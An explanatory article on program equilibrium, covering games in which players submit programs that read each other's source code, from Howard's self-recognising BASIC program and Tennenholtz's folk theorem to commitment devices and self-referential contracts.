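# Program equilibrium: game theory for programs that read one another's source code

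## Games whose players submit programs

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program instead of acting directly. Each program receives the source code of the others and then chooses an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no single player would gain by submitting a different one. The name comes from Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, although the idea is twenty years older. The concept is interesting because reading code makes some outcomes stable, above all cooperation between strangers who meet only once, which players who act directly cannot sustain.

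### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Nearly all of this literature starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. In the table, Row's payoff comes first.

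| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the game as a choice between a small gain for oneself and a larger gain for a stranger. Adjusted to the payoffs above, his example lets each player either take one unit (defect) or give the other player two units (cooperate). Each player ends with 2 if both give and 1 if both take. Each cares only about their own total.

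Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these same payoffs and lists the arguments for playing D. The strongest is that D strictly dominates C, meaning it gives a player more whatever the other does: 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. D is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1 and C guarantees nothing. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. From (C, C) either player gains by switching to D, and when only one player cooperates, that player gains by switching. From (D, D) a player who switches loses one unit. Randomizing does not help either, because a player who cooperates with probability x gets x units less on average than by defecting. So both players defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 2 they would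 get from mutual cooperation.

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport tentatively put forward an argument for cooperation. Two fully rational players in identical positions will reason identically and so make the same choice. That leaves only (C, C) and (D, D), and (C, C) gives both a higher payoff. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". Howard thought the argument unusual, and instead of trying to settle it by debating free will and backwards causation, his paper replaces the people with computer programs. This makes it easier to establish whether the players think alike, because that can be read at least partly from their code.

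### Programs in place of actions

A program game is built on an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, called the base game. The base game has players 1 to n. Player i has a finite set of actions Aᵢ and a utility function uᵢ, which gives player i's payoff for every combination of actions. The program game has the same players, but player i instead chooses a program from PROGᵢ, the set of admissible programs in some agreed language.

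With two players the rest of the definition is short. Write p₁(p₂) for the output of program p₁ when its input is the text of p₂. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, then player i receives

uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

as Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, writes it. In words: run each program on the other's text, take the two actions that come out, and look up the payoffs in the base game's table. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if there is no program p₁′ in PROG₁ with

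u₁(p₁′(p₂), p₂(p₁′)) > u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

and no such improvement for player 2. For n players the definition is the same, except that each program receives the texts of all the others.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, not of the base game. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) distinguishes a game G, which the programs play, from a higher-level game G′, which their designers play. The designers choose simultaneously and do not see each other's programs before submitting. Only the programs read one another's source code. The designers also do all the strategic calculation. A program need not maximise anything, and saying that it "cooperates" means only that it outputs C.

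In the inequality above, p₁′ occurs twice on the left because a player who switches programs changes both their own output and the input to the other player's program, which may then return a different action. The base game's dominance argument for D does not apply here, because it holds the opponent's action fixed, and in the program game a player can hold only the opponent's text fixed. For example, CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's text is identical to its own, so a player who faces it earns 2 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else.

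Reading the opponent's code does not help by itself. Oesterheld's example in the interview is a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's text is an "a" and otherwise defects. The rules allow this program, but it is not part of any equilibrium. The best reply to it is a program that has an "a" as its fifth character and defects, which earns 3. The first program's owner then gets 0 and would have done better by submitting a program that always defects.

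Every pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) of a base game carries over into the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. Suppose (a₁, a₂) is such an equilibrium, and each player i submits the program that outputs aᵢ whatever it reads. If player 1 submits something else, player 2's program still outputs a₂, so player 1 has the same options as in the base game, and none of them does better than a₁. The same is true for player 2. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the two simplest programs of this kind CooperateBot, which always outputs C, and DefectBot, which always outputs D. Since mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, (DefectBot, DefectBot) is a program equilibrium. Access to source code adds equilibria and removes none of the old ones, which leaves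 open why players should end up in a good one.

### Payoffs the players can reach, and payoffs they can refuse

A program may also randomise. In Tennenholtz's small programming language every program ends in an instruction DO(x, y), which means: play C with probability x and D with probability y. A probability distribution over actions is a mixed strategy, and payoffs then become expected payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2, independently, with probability y, the expected payoffs are

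u₁ = 1 − x + 2y and u₂ = 1 − y + 2x.

This is the story of taking and giving again: cooperation costs a player one unit and brings the other player two.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if some choice of mixed strategies produces it. The feasible payoffs of this game form a parallelogram with corners (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), which the two formulas trace out as x and y run from 0 to 1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes payoffs that are feasible without correlation, when the players randomise separately, from those feasible with it, when both can see the same coin. The two sets are the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, but they differ in the Battle of the Sexes. In that game both players receive 0 unless they choose the same action, matching on a gives (2, 1), and matching on b gives (1, 2). If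 a shared fair coin sends both players to a or both to b, each receives 1.5 on average. With separate coins the players sometimes choose different actions, and the best equal payoff they can get is 0.75 each. Tennenholtz's results concern independent randomisation only.

The other notion that the theory needs is a floor under each player's payoff. A player's minimax value is the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold that player, if the player responds as well as possible to what they do. For player 1 in a two-player game,

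v₁ = min over s₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂),

where s₂ ranges over player 2's mixed strategies and a₁ over player 1's actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the calculation takes two steps. Whatever y is, player 1 does best with x = 0, which pays 1 + 2y. Player 2 makes this as small as possible with y = 0. So the minimax value is 1, for player 2 as well by symmetry, and the harshest thing one player can do to the other is to defect. In other games the harshest punishment is itself a mixture. In the Battle of the Sexes, player 2 can hold player 1 to 1 by playing b for certain, but to 2/3 by playing a one time in three.

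Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax value. No program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can give a player less than 1, because that player could switch to DefectBot and guarantee at least 1 against any program. The feasible payoffs that meet this condition form a smaller region with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). At (2.5, 1), player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, similar to those long known for repeated games, which shows that program equilibria can reach every point in this region, including mutual cooperation at (2, 2).

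### Programs that contain their own text

CliqueBot has to compare the opponent's source code with its own, and many later programs have to pass their own source code to the opponent's program. The game can be defined so that each program receives its own source code as an extra input. Oesterheld's note does this for convenience and adds that the extra input isn't necessary, because a program can be written to reproduce its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine.

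A program can recognize an exact copy of itself by storing half of its text and using that half twice. It cannot store a complete copy for comparison because, as Rubinstein (1998) points out in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, the whole program contains more symbols than any text stored inside it. Howard first describes the method in English. The algorithm consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only a text identical to the algorithm passes both checks.

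Howard's appendix turns this into a working BASIC program of 37 lines. The first 18 lines are the instructions it runs, the next 18 store those same lines as data, and the last marks the end. The program compares its stored lines with the opponent's first 18 lines, then puts the word DATA in front of each and compares them with the next 18. If all of these lines and the closing line match, it prints "Same Program".

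Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that computable procedures can refer to their own code, so the approach is not limited to BASIC or to comparing texts. A designer can therefore write "this program" inside a program without making the definition circular. The diagonal lemma likewise allows self-reference in formulas of arithmetic, which Barasz and colleagues use in place of programs.

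### Programs that never finish

Circularity does come back when the programs run. The most natural plan for a program that can read its opponent is probably to predict the opponent's action and respond to it. Howard considers a program that does this by simulating the opponent, with its own text as the opponent's input, and choosing the best response. This works against a constant program. But if both players submit programs of this sort, the first starts to run the second, which starts to run the first, and so on without end. Neither program ever outputs an action, so the payoff formula has no actions to apply to.

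A designer also cannot add a check that always spots such cases in advance, because this is a version of the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. Rubinstein gives the argument in game form. Suppose a program H could read any program and correctly report whether that program halts when its input is the text of H. Let K be a program that runs its opponent on K's own text. If the answer is "it halts", K loops forever; if the answer is "it does not halt", K stops. When K plays against H, any answer H gives about K is false, and if H gives no answer it has also failed, so H cannot exist.

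The definition of a program game therefore needs a rule about halting, and authors have chosen different rules. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program stops, and a player who submits a faulty program receives a payoff worse than any in the base game. Howard limits the time or the number of steps. Rubinstein gives each player a default action that takes effect when the machine produces no valid output, and Oesterheld's note also allows D as a default. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and count a change of program as a deviation only if the programs still halt with probability 1.

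The default action assigned to a program that never halts can determine whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium. Suppose both players submit a program that runs its opponent and copies the opponent's action. Neither copy halts. If the default is C, both players get 2, and the pair is an equilibrium because the copier always matches its opponent, so no deviation can earn more than 2. If the default is D, both get 1, and either player would gain by switching to CooperateBot, because the other program would copy its C.

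### The early papers and the names

R. Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, described the self-recognising program and its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard, at the London School of Economics, found the same result independently, learned of McAfee's paper only as the 1988 article was about to go to print, and acknowledged it there in a closing note. Howard took the setting from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a single whole number that encodes an entire text. Barasz and colleagues remark that Binmore's analysis rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

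Rubinstein's 1998 lectures on bounded rationality present the setting as a "machine game" and use it to distinguish good reasons for cooperating from bad ones. A machine can carry out the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", but "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not an algorithm, because it does not determine an action when both players follow it.

Tennenholtz came to the question from computer science. The 2004 paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz had in mind software agents that trade on the Internet for their users. The paper introduced the general definition and the name "program equilibrium". Sources differ on who originated the concept. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard and say Tennenholtz formalised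 it further, while Oesterheld, in the interview, dates the first proposal to 1984 and counts about three later reinventions.

"Open-source game theory" is a later and broader term, which appears in the title of a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch. Critch and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the study of how agents that can read each other's code interact, whether or not their designers are in equilibrium. ("Open source" here means only that the code is readable, whatever its licence.) They consider this study "broader and more fundamental" than that of program equilibrium because an equilibrium among designers presupposes that the designers can foresee what their programs will do to each other. When programs reason about one another, even a single match can surprise their designers, and it makes little sense to model people as choosing optimally among programs whose behaviour they cannot predict.

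Critch and colleagues apply the idea to human institutions as well as to software, since one company can read another's bylaws. Oesterheld prefers a more literal application, to AI systems deployed by different parties. The program game describes their situation almost exactly, but only if they publish the code, as a charity might do with the system that decides its donations.

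## Programs that compare each other's text

CliqueBot is the simplest program that sustains cooperation. In Tennenholtz's language it reads:

IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1); STOP;

The program compares the two submitted texts, P1 and P2, character by character. It plays C with certainty if they match and D with certainty if they don't. Barasz and colleagues named it after the "clique" of identical programs it cooperates with.

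### Why two copies are an equilibrium

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs play C and each player gets 2. If player 1 instead submits some other text p, the test P1 = P2 fails and player 2's program plays D. If p cooperates with probability x, player 1 then gets 1 − x, which is at most 1. Every deviation therefore lowers player 1's payoff by at least 1. The same holds for player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

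This proof holds whatever p does. Player 2's program would defect against DefectBot, CooperateBot, or CliqueBot with one extra space. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove the result in one line for every Prisoner's Dilemma: a deviator faces D, so it can earn at most the payoff of mutual defection, which is less than that of mutual cooperation.

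Howard shows the advantage with an imaginary tournament of five programs that always defect and five that recognise copies of themselves. Each program plays every other program once. Each defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recognising program earns 2 against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

### One program for any number of players

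With more than two players, the test P1 = P2 is not enough. The players may have agreed to do different things, and if one of them breaks the agreement, the others need to know which one, because the harshest punishment for player 1 may be harmless to player 2. Tennenholtz's solution is a longer program that all n players submit, so comparing texts still shows whether each player has kept to the agreement. A built-in value, MY_INDEX, tells the program which player it is acting for.

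The program stores n² strategies. The players have agreed to play n of them, s₁ to sₙ. The rest are punishments, where m(k, j) is player j's part in holding player k to the minimax value. With three players, the program works as follows.

| Whose text differs | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Player 3 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| Player 1's | anything | m(1, 2) | m(1, 3) |
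| Player 2's | m(2, 1) | anything | m(2, 3) |
| Player 3's | m(3, 1) | m(3, 2) | anything |

When the program runs for player j, it goes through the other players in order and compares each player's submitted text with its own. At the first mismatch, say with player k, it plays m(k, j) and stops. If it finds no mismatch, it plays sⱼ.

If only player k submits a different text, all the other programs find that mismatch, so they punish the same player without communicating. If two players deviate together, the remaining programs punish only the one with the lower number, so the two might gain by deviating jointly. The programs still form a Nash equilibrium, which has to withstand only deviations by single players. Barasz and colleagues credit later work by Monderer and Tennenholtz with equilibria that also withstand deviations by coalitions.

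### The folk theorem

In Cooper and colleagues' statement of Tennenholtz's theorem, payoffs w₁, …, wₙ are achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if they are feasible without correlation and individually rational.

Suppose first that the payoffs meet both conditions. Because they are feasible, some independently played strategies s₁, …, sₙ produce them. Let every player submit the program above with these strategies stored in it. All the texts then match, so the players get w₁, …, wₙ. If player i submits a different text, the others switch to their punishments for i. By the definition of the minimax value vᵢ, no action gives player i more than vᵢ against those punishments, and randomising only averages the payoffs from those actions. Since wᵢ is at least vᵢ, player i does not gain.

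Tennenholtz writes out only this half of the proof. For the converse, the payoffs in any program equilibrium are feasible because every program ends in a DO instruction with a mixed strategy, and the computer draws each player's action separately. It remains to show that no player i gets less than vᵢ.

With two players this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees each player a mixed strategy that earns at least vᵢ on average against anything the opponent does. A player who was getting less could gain by submitting a program that always plays this strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that program is DefectBot.

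With three players there may be no such strategy. Suppose everyone chooses a or b, and player 3 gets 0 if all three choices are the same and 1 otherwise. If players 1 and 2 randomise separately, the worst they can do to player 3 is to toss a fair coin each. Whatever player 3 then chooses, all three match a quarter of the time, so v₃ = 3/4. But no strategy guarantees player 3 more than 1/2, because the other two might both play whichever action player 3 uses more often.

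The small language closes this gap. Its programs can test whether two submitted texts are equal, but they cannot search a text or run it. If player i submits a text that nobody else has submitted, every comparison between it and another player's text gives the answer "different". The other programs therefore play the same strategies against any new text. Player i can work out those strategies and submit a program that always plays the best reply to them, adding a superfluous semicolon if needed to make the text new. This gives player i at least vᵢ, because vᵢ is the lowest payoff to which independent strategies can hold a player who makes the best reply. A player getting less than vᵢ would therefore gain by deviating, so no equilibrium gives player i less than vᵢ. In a richer language, programs might be able to predict what player 3's program will do and match it, which could lower the floor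 below 3/4.

### An unequal equilibrium

The theorem covers much more than mutual cooperation. Suppose the agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma is that player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. With x = 1 and y = 1/2, the payoffs are

u₁ = 1 − 1 + 2 × ½ = 1 and u₂ = 1 − ½ + 2 × 1 = 2.5.

Both players submit the same program, which plays D if the other program's text differs from its own. If the texts match, it plays DO(1, 0) for player 1 and DO(½, ½) for player 2, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2.5. If either player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so this is also an equilibrium, even though player 1 always cooperates and gets no more than under mutual defection.

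Player 1 would do equally well here by switching to DefectBot. If player 2 instead concedes a little and cooperates with probability 0.6, the payoffs are 1.2 and 2.4, and either player would lose by deviating.

The base game has a single equilibrium, but the equilibrium payoffs of the program game fill exactly half the area of the parallelogram of feasible payoffs. The theorem therefore predicts very little about which outcome the players would reach. Mutual cooperation can be stable, but so can mutual defection and a bargain in which one player takes the whole gain. Each agreement also requires a different program text. If player 1 submits the program for (2, 2) and player 2 submits the one for (1, 2.5), the texts differ and both programs defect.

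### What the small language leaves out

Tennenholtz's loop-free language has only assignments, equality tests, IF–THEN–ELSE, DO and STOP. A program is valid if every branch reaches a DO with a definite strategy, which anyone can check by reading the program. Tennenholtz notes that other languages would also work, as long as each program reaches a DO whatever the other players submit.

The penalty for an invalid program falls only on the player who submits it, and everyone else receives a higher payoff than in any outcome of the base game. Under this rule, no equilibrium contains an invalid program, because its owner would always gain by replacing it with a valid one. Players also cannot hurt the others by deliberately submitting an invalid program.

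The theorem also assumes that programs can store any probability exactly. A computer that keeps k binary digits can store a probability only to within 2⁻ᵏ, but Tennenholtz says that the results can be adapted to this. The loss is small. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, player 2 punishes player 1 by playing a with probability 1/3. With eight binary digits, the nearest probability is 85/256, which leaves player 1 with 171/256, or about 0.668 instead of 0.667.

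Independent mixing is a more serious restriction. Each DO instruction makes its own random draw, so programs in this language cannot reach payoffs that require a shared coin flip. Tennenholtz points out that the result involves no "convex hull" of programs, meaning that players cannot average two agreements by using each half the time. They can reach correlated payoffs in a different setting, where they choose their commitment devices at random. Independent mixing also weakens punishments. In the three-player game above, players 1 and 2 could hold player 3 to 1/2 instead of 3/4 if they used a shared coin flip to choose the same action.

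### The fragility objection

Howard described the main difficulty in 1988. Anyone can copy the self-recognising BASIC program, insert some extra spaces in one line and change the matching DATA line. The new program also recognises itself, but it and the original defect against each other. In a population of such variants, programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, however small the differences, which Howard says is "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare the situation to a war between "incompatible cliques".

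Renaming a variable has the same effect as adding a space, and so does using a different programming language. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one CliqueBot written in C++ and another in Python, which defect against each other. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld imagines one author who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". Both authors want to cooperate, but their programs defect because the texts differ, and each author gets 1.

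The equilibrium proof still holds, because an equilibrium requires only that each player's program be a best reply to the one the other player actually submits. The objection is that two people are unlikely to write identical programs. Oesterheld concedes in the interview that "robustness" is still an intuitive notion in this literature, not defined by any solution concept, and recalls a game theorist at a conference who found this strange.

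In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch does limited damage because CliqueBot is unexploitable. Suppose a player expects the opponent to submit the identical text with probability q and some other version of CliqueBot otherwise. Submitting CliqueBot then gives an average payoff of 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, while DefectBot gives 1. A mismatch loses the chance to cooperate but leaves the player no worse off than in the ordinary game. Mismatches can do more harm in other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, if two mismatched programs play their stored punishments, both players get 2/3, which is less than either would get if both chose the same action. With three players, a stray space in player 3's text makes players 1 and 2 punish player 3, while player 3's program punishes player 1, where it finds its first mismatch.

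Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge reject comparing the programs' behaviour instead of their text as a remedy, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. They use model checking instead, which automatically verifies whether a system satisfies a logical formula. Even a perfect test of behaviour would not help the two programmers in Oesterheld's example. As Filan points out in the interview, their programs do behave differently, because each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

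### Agreeing on a text, and other replies

The players can also agree on a text in advance. One says which program they intend to submit and asks the other to submit the same one. Neither then gains by breaking the agreement, so nobody has to enforce it. Strangers could use a published standard text. Oesterheld accepts that this may sometimes work, but thinks it is difficult when people write their programs independently, at different times, or for tasks much more complicated than a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players also have to bargain over payoffs before they can settle the wording, because player 1 would prefer the text for (2, 2) and player 2 the one for (1, 2.5).

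Sometimes programs have identical text without any agreement. Oesterheld mentions two copies of the same language model playing each other, and remarks that it is quite normal for a program to exist in many copies. The fragility objection applies mainly to programs with different authors, so it has little force in such cases.

Howard's own reply is to compare less of the text. A program could look up which subroutine the opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate if that subroutine is identical to its own, even if the rest of the code differs. Howard likens the subroutine to a shared gene. Biologists have considered a gene that gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and makes them altruistic towards others with the label. Mutants that have the beard but not the altruism can exploit these carriers. Howard's programs can avoid this problem because they check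 for the subroutine itself rather than a separate label. But the check must also establish that the subroutine determines the opponent's move, since a program could contain the subroutine and never run it. That requires either some analysis of the opponent's program or an agreed layout for the whole file.

A program can also compare its opponent's text with a list of acceptable texts. Howard notes that two different programs can be written to recognise each other, even if neither recognises itself. Barasz and colleagues consider longer lists, and warn that an author must include only programs that would cooperate in return. They call the result brittle, because someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list, and the program cannot evaluate one that isn't listed.

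Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, replaces identity with "kinship", a relation between programs that an algorithm can always check. For example, two programs could count as kin if they differ only in spacing and variable names. Nakayama proves that some programs cooperate with all their kin, but that for every such program there is another that sacrifices itself by cooperating with the first program's kin while they defect against it. Nakayama also proves that kinship-recognising programs of one class cannot recognise those of another, even when both classes use the same kinship relation, so the cliques are larger but still separate.

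All these replies make some differences harmless, but the programmers still have to agree beforehand on which ones. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld calls the copy-based equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice", which seems right for programs whose programmers have never been in contact. Oesterheld's later note compares CliqueBot with four sturdier programs that were designed for the same purpose but rely on proofs or simulation. With suitable settings, those four all cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other.

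## Commitments and contracts that refer to one another

Economists met the same problem in business and law, where people already make commitments that depend on other people's commitments. A shop may advertise a television for $500 and promise to match any competitor's price. This promise removes the competitor's reason to charge less, since a price cut that the shop matches at once wins no customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007), the working version of a 2010 article, cites earlier results in which such clauses make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

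A small change of wording makes the promise impossible to keep. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, each shop's price has to be $50 below the other's. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to copying the opponent's action and the other commits to doing the opposite of what the opponent does, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

### Devices that respond to devices

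Kalai and colleagues let a commitment respond to the opponent's commitment, but never to the opponent's final action. Anything to which a player can hand over the decision counts as a commitment device, such as an advertisement, a lawyer or a program. In a two-player base game, player i chooses a device dᵢ from a set Dᵢ, and a response function R gives the pair of actions that results from each pair of devices. Player i then receives

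uᵢ(R(d₁, d₂)).

The only requirement is that R gives an answer for every pair. The two shops meet it if each advertisement consists of a posted price and a rule that responds to the competitor's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. A program game is the special case in which the devices are programs and R is the result of running each program on the other's text.

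In 1971 Nigel Howard (not the Howard of the BASIC program) had tried to describe such strategies with an infinite hierarchy. A player picks an action at the lowest level and, at each higher level, a rule for responding to the opponent's choice one level down. The response function makes this hierarchy unnecessary.

Kalai and colleagues also want commitment to be voluntary, so each player must be able to play the base game in the ordinary way. For every action there is a neutral device that always plays it, and the opponent's devices must respond identically to all of a player's neutral devices. The opponent's devices can therefore detect that a player has not committed, but not which action the player will take. A player who expects less than their minimax value can get at least that much by declining to commit and playing the best reply to whatever the opponent's device does against uncommitted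 players.

The paper's example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. A tough lawyer always defects, and a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the usual payoffs, and ignoring the lawyers' fees, one spouse earns:

| This spouse's choice | Other hires flexible | Other hires tough | Other plays C alone | Other plays D alone |
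|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **C, no lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **D, no lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice in every column, and better in the first. Each spouse can therefore hire one without guessing what the other will do, whereas a player choosing CliqueBot has to guess. But this depends on the list of lawyers being short. If the list also included a second kind of flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with others of the second kind, each spouse's best choice would again depend on the other's.

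### A coin toss written into the devices

Players can both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without randomising. Kalai and colleagues' main result, however, concerns games in which the players would like to take turns but meet only once, for example when two firms decide whether to enter a market that has room for one.

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 enters** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
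| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Entering strictly dominates staying out, so in the only Nash equilibrium both firms enter and get 1 each, which is also each firm's minimax value. They would average 5 each if they tossed a fair coin and only the winner entered. A coin alone doesn't help, because the loser would enter anyway and get 1 instead of 0.

Tennenholtz's programs can bind the loser, but they cannot share the coin. If each program enters with probability p, independently, each firm expects

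p × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10) = 10p − 9p².

This is largest at p = 5/9, where it equals 25/9, or about 2.78. Even then, both firms enter 31% of the time and neither enters 20% of the time.

In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each player's device has three parts: a plan, which is a probability distribution over the outcomes of the base game; a number between 0 and 1; and a fallback action. If the two players' plans are identical, the construction adds their numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, each player plays their fallback action.

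Suppose the plan is that only firm 1 enters if the result is below 0.5, and only firm 2 enters otherwise. Each firm draws a number uniformly at random and submits it. If firm 1 submits 0.83 and firm 2 submits 0.41, the sum is 1.24. Dropping the whole number gives 0.24, so firm 1 enters alone and earns 10. Whatever number firm 1 picks, adding firm 2's random number makes the result uniform, so firm 1 cannot change the odds. If firm 1 submits a different plan, firm 2 falls back to entering, and firm 1 earns at most 1. Neither firm gains by deviating, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

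The same construction proves the commitment folk theorem. For every finite two-player game, there is one voluntary device space whose equilibria reach all payoffs that are individually rational and feasible with correlation. In the entry game, these payoffs form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (9, 1) and (1, 9). A device with a blank plan is the neutral device. Reaching every point takes infinitely many devices, except in games whose feasible payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A finite set of devices is enough if the probabilities are all multiples of 1/n. For the fair coin, each firm needs to submit only one random bit.

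These devices output a definite action, while Tennenholtz's programs can mix. This doesn't necessarily make the devices weaker, because a player can write a random number into a device before submitting it. The other player's device can read that number, so both actions can depend on it. This wouldn't work with a number drawn while a program is running, because the other side cannot see it. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only equilibria in which the players choose their programs without randomising.

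The fragility objection still applies. Kalai and colleagues concede that their construction requires substantial coordination, because any difference between the plans makes both players switch to their punishment strategies. They suggest a default plan that players could adopt without spelling it out, such as the individually rational one with the largest total payoff.

### Contracts that mention each other

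Kalai and colleagues designed their set of devices to give the result they wanted. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that several papers in this literature avoid an infinite regress by restricting the available contracts. Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, instead allow any contract that players can write in a general language, that of arithmetic.

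Peters and Szentes use the example of a tax law. Pennsylvania exempts workers from other states if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's workers in return, so the other state needs a reciprocal law too. A reciprocal law is then one that grants the exemption to states with a reciprocal law, which is circular. Peters and Szentes reject simply adding "the reciprocal law" to the list of permitted laws and stipulating what happens when two states pass it, because they think this assumes the answer.

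They remove the circularity with Gödel codes. Write [c] for the code of a text c, and ⟨n⟩ for the text whose code is n. The obvious attempt is a contract that cooperates if the code of the other contract is n, where n is the contract's own code. But changing n changes the text, and therefore the code, and in general no n fits. Peters and Szentes start instead from a template T with a blank x:

T(x): play C if the code of the other contract is [⟨x⟩(x)], and D otherwise.

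The expression ⟨x⟩(x) means the text whose code is x, with the number x written in its blank. The template has a code too, say g. Writing g in the template's blank gives a contract, T(g), that cooperates if the other contract's code is [⟨g⟩(g)]. Since ⟨g⟩ is the template, ⟨g⟩(g) is the template with g in its blank, which is T(g). So T(g) cooperates only with T(g), although its own code appears nowhere in its text. Howard's program uses the same trick with its quoted instructions.

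The method also lets different contracts refer to each other. With m players, there are m templates with m blanks each, and each template's blanks are filled with the codes of all m templates. Each contract then specifies what all the others should be. One state's law can therefore grant a full exemption while the other's grants a partial one. If exactly one player's contract is not the one specified, the others punish that player; otherwise everyone takes the agreed action. A judge who doesn't know about Gödel codes could still enforce such a contract, because its text can explain the coding.

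When everyone knows the payoffs, these contracts support exactly the combinations of definite actions that give each player at least their minimax value (with punishments also limited to definite actions). A player can always secure this value by offering a contract that leaves all of their actions open, as neutral devices allow in the work of Kalai and colleagues.

A definable contract needs only a formula, not a program that computes it, so it cannot fail to halt. But no definable contract can cooperate with exactly the texts that express the same function as a target contract, although Peters and Szentes say in their 2009 working version that one could. For any arithmetical sentence, the other player could submit a text that amounts to "act like the target if this sentence is true, and do the opposite if it is false". The first contract would cooperate with that text exactly when the sentence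 is true, so it would define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no arithmetical formula can do. A contract can instead test whether two texts are provably equivalent, which would deal with stray spaces and renamed variables.

### Conditions that fit together

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge let programs refer directly to each other's actions, the opposite of the approach taken by Kalai and colleagues. In a one-shot game, each program is a condition for playing C, and the player plays D if the condition fails. They determine which outcomes are "coherent" without running the programs. An outcome is coherent if each player's action agrees with that player's condition.

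| Player 1 cooperates if and only if | Player 2 cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
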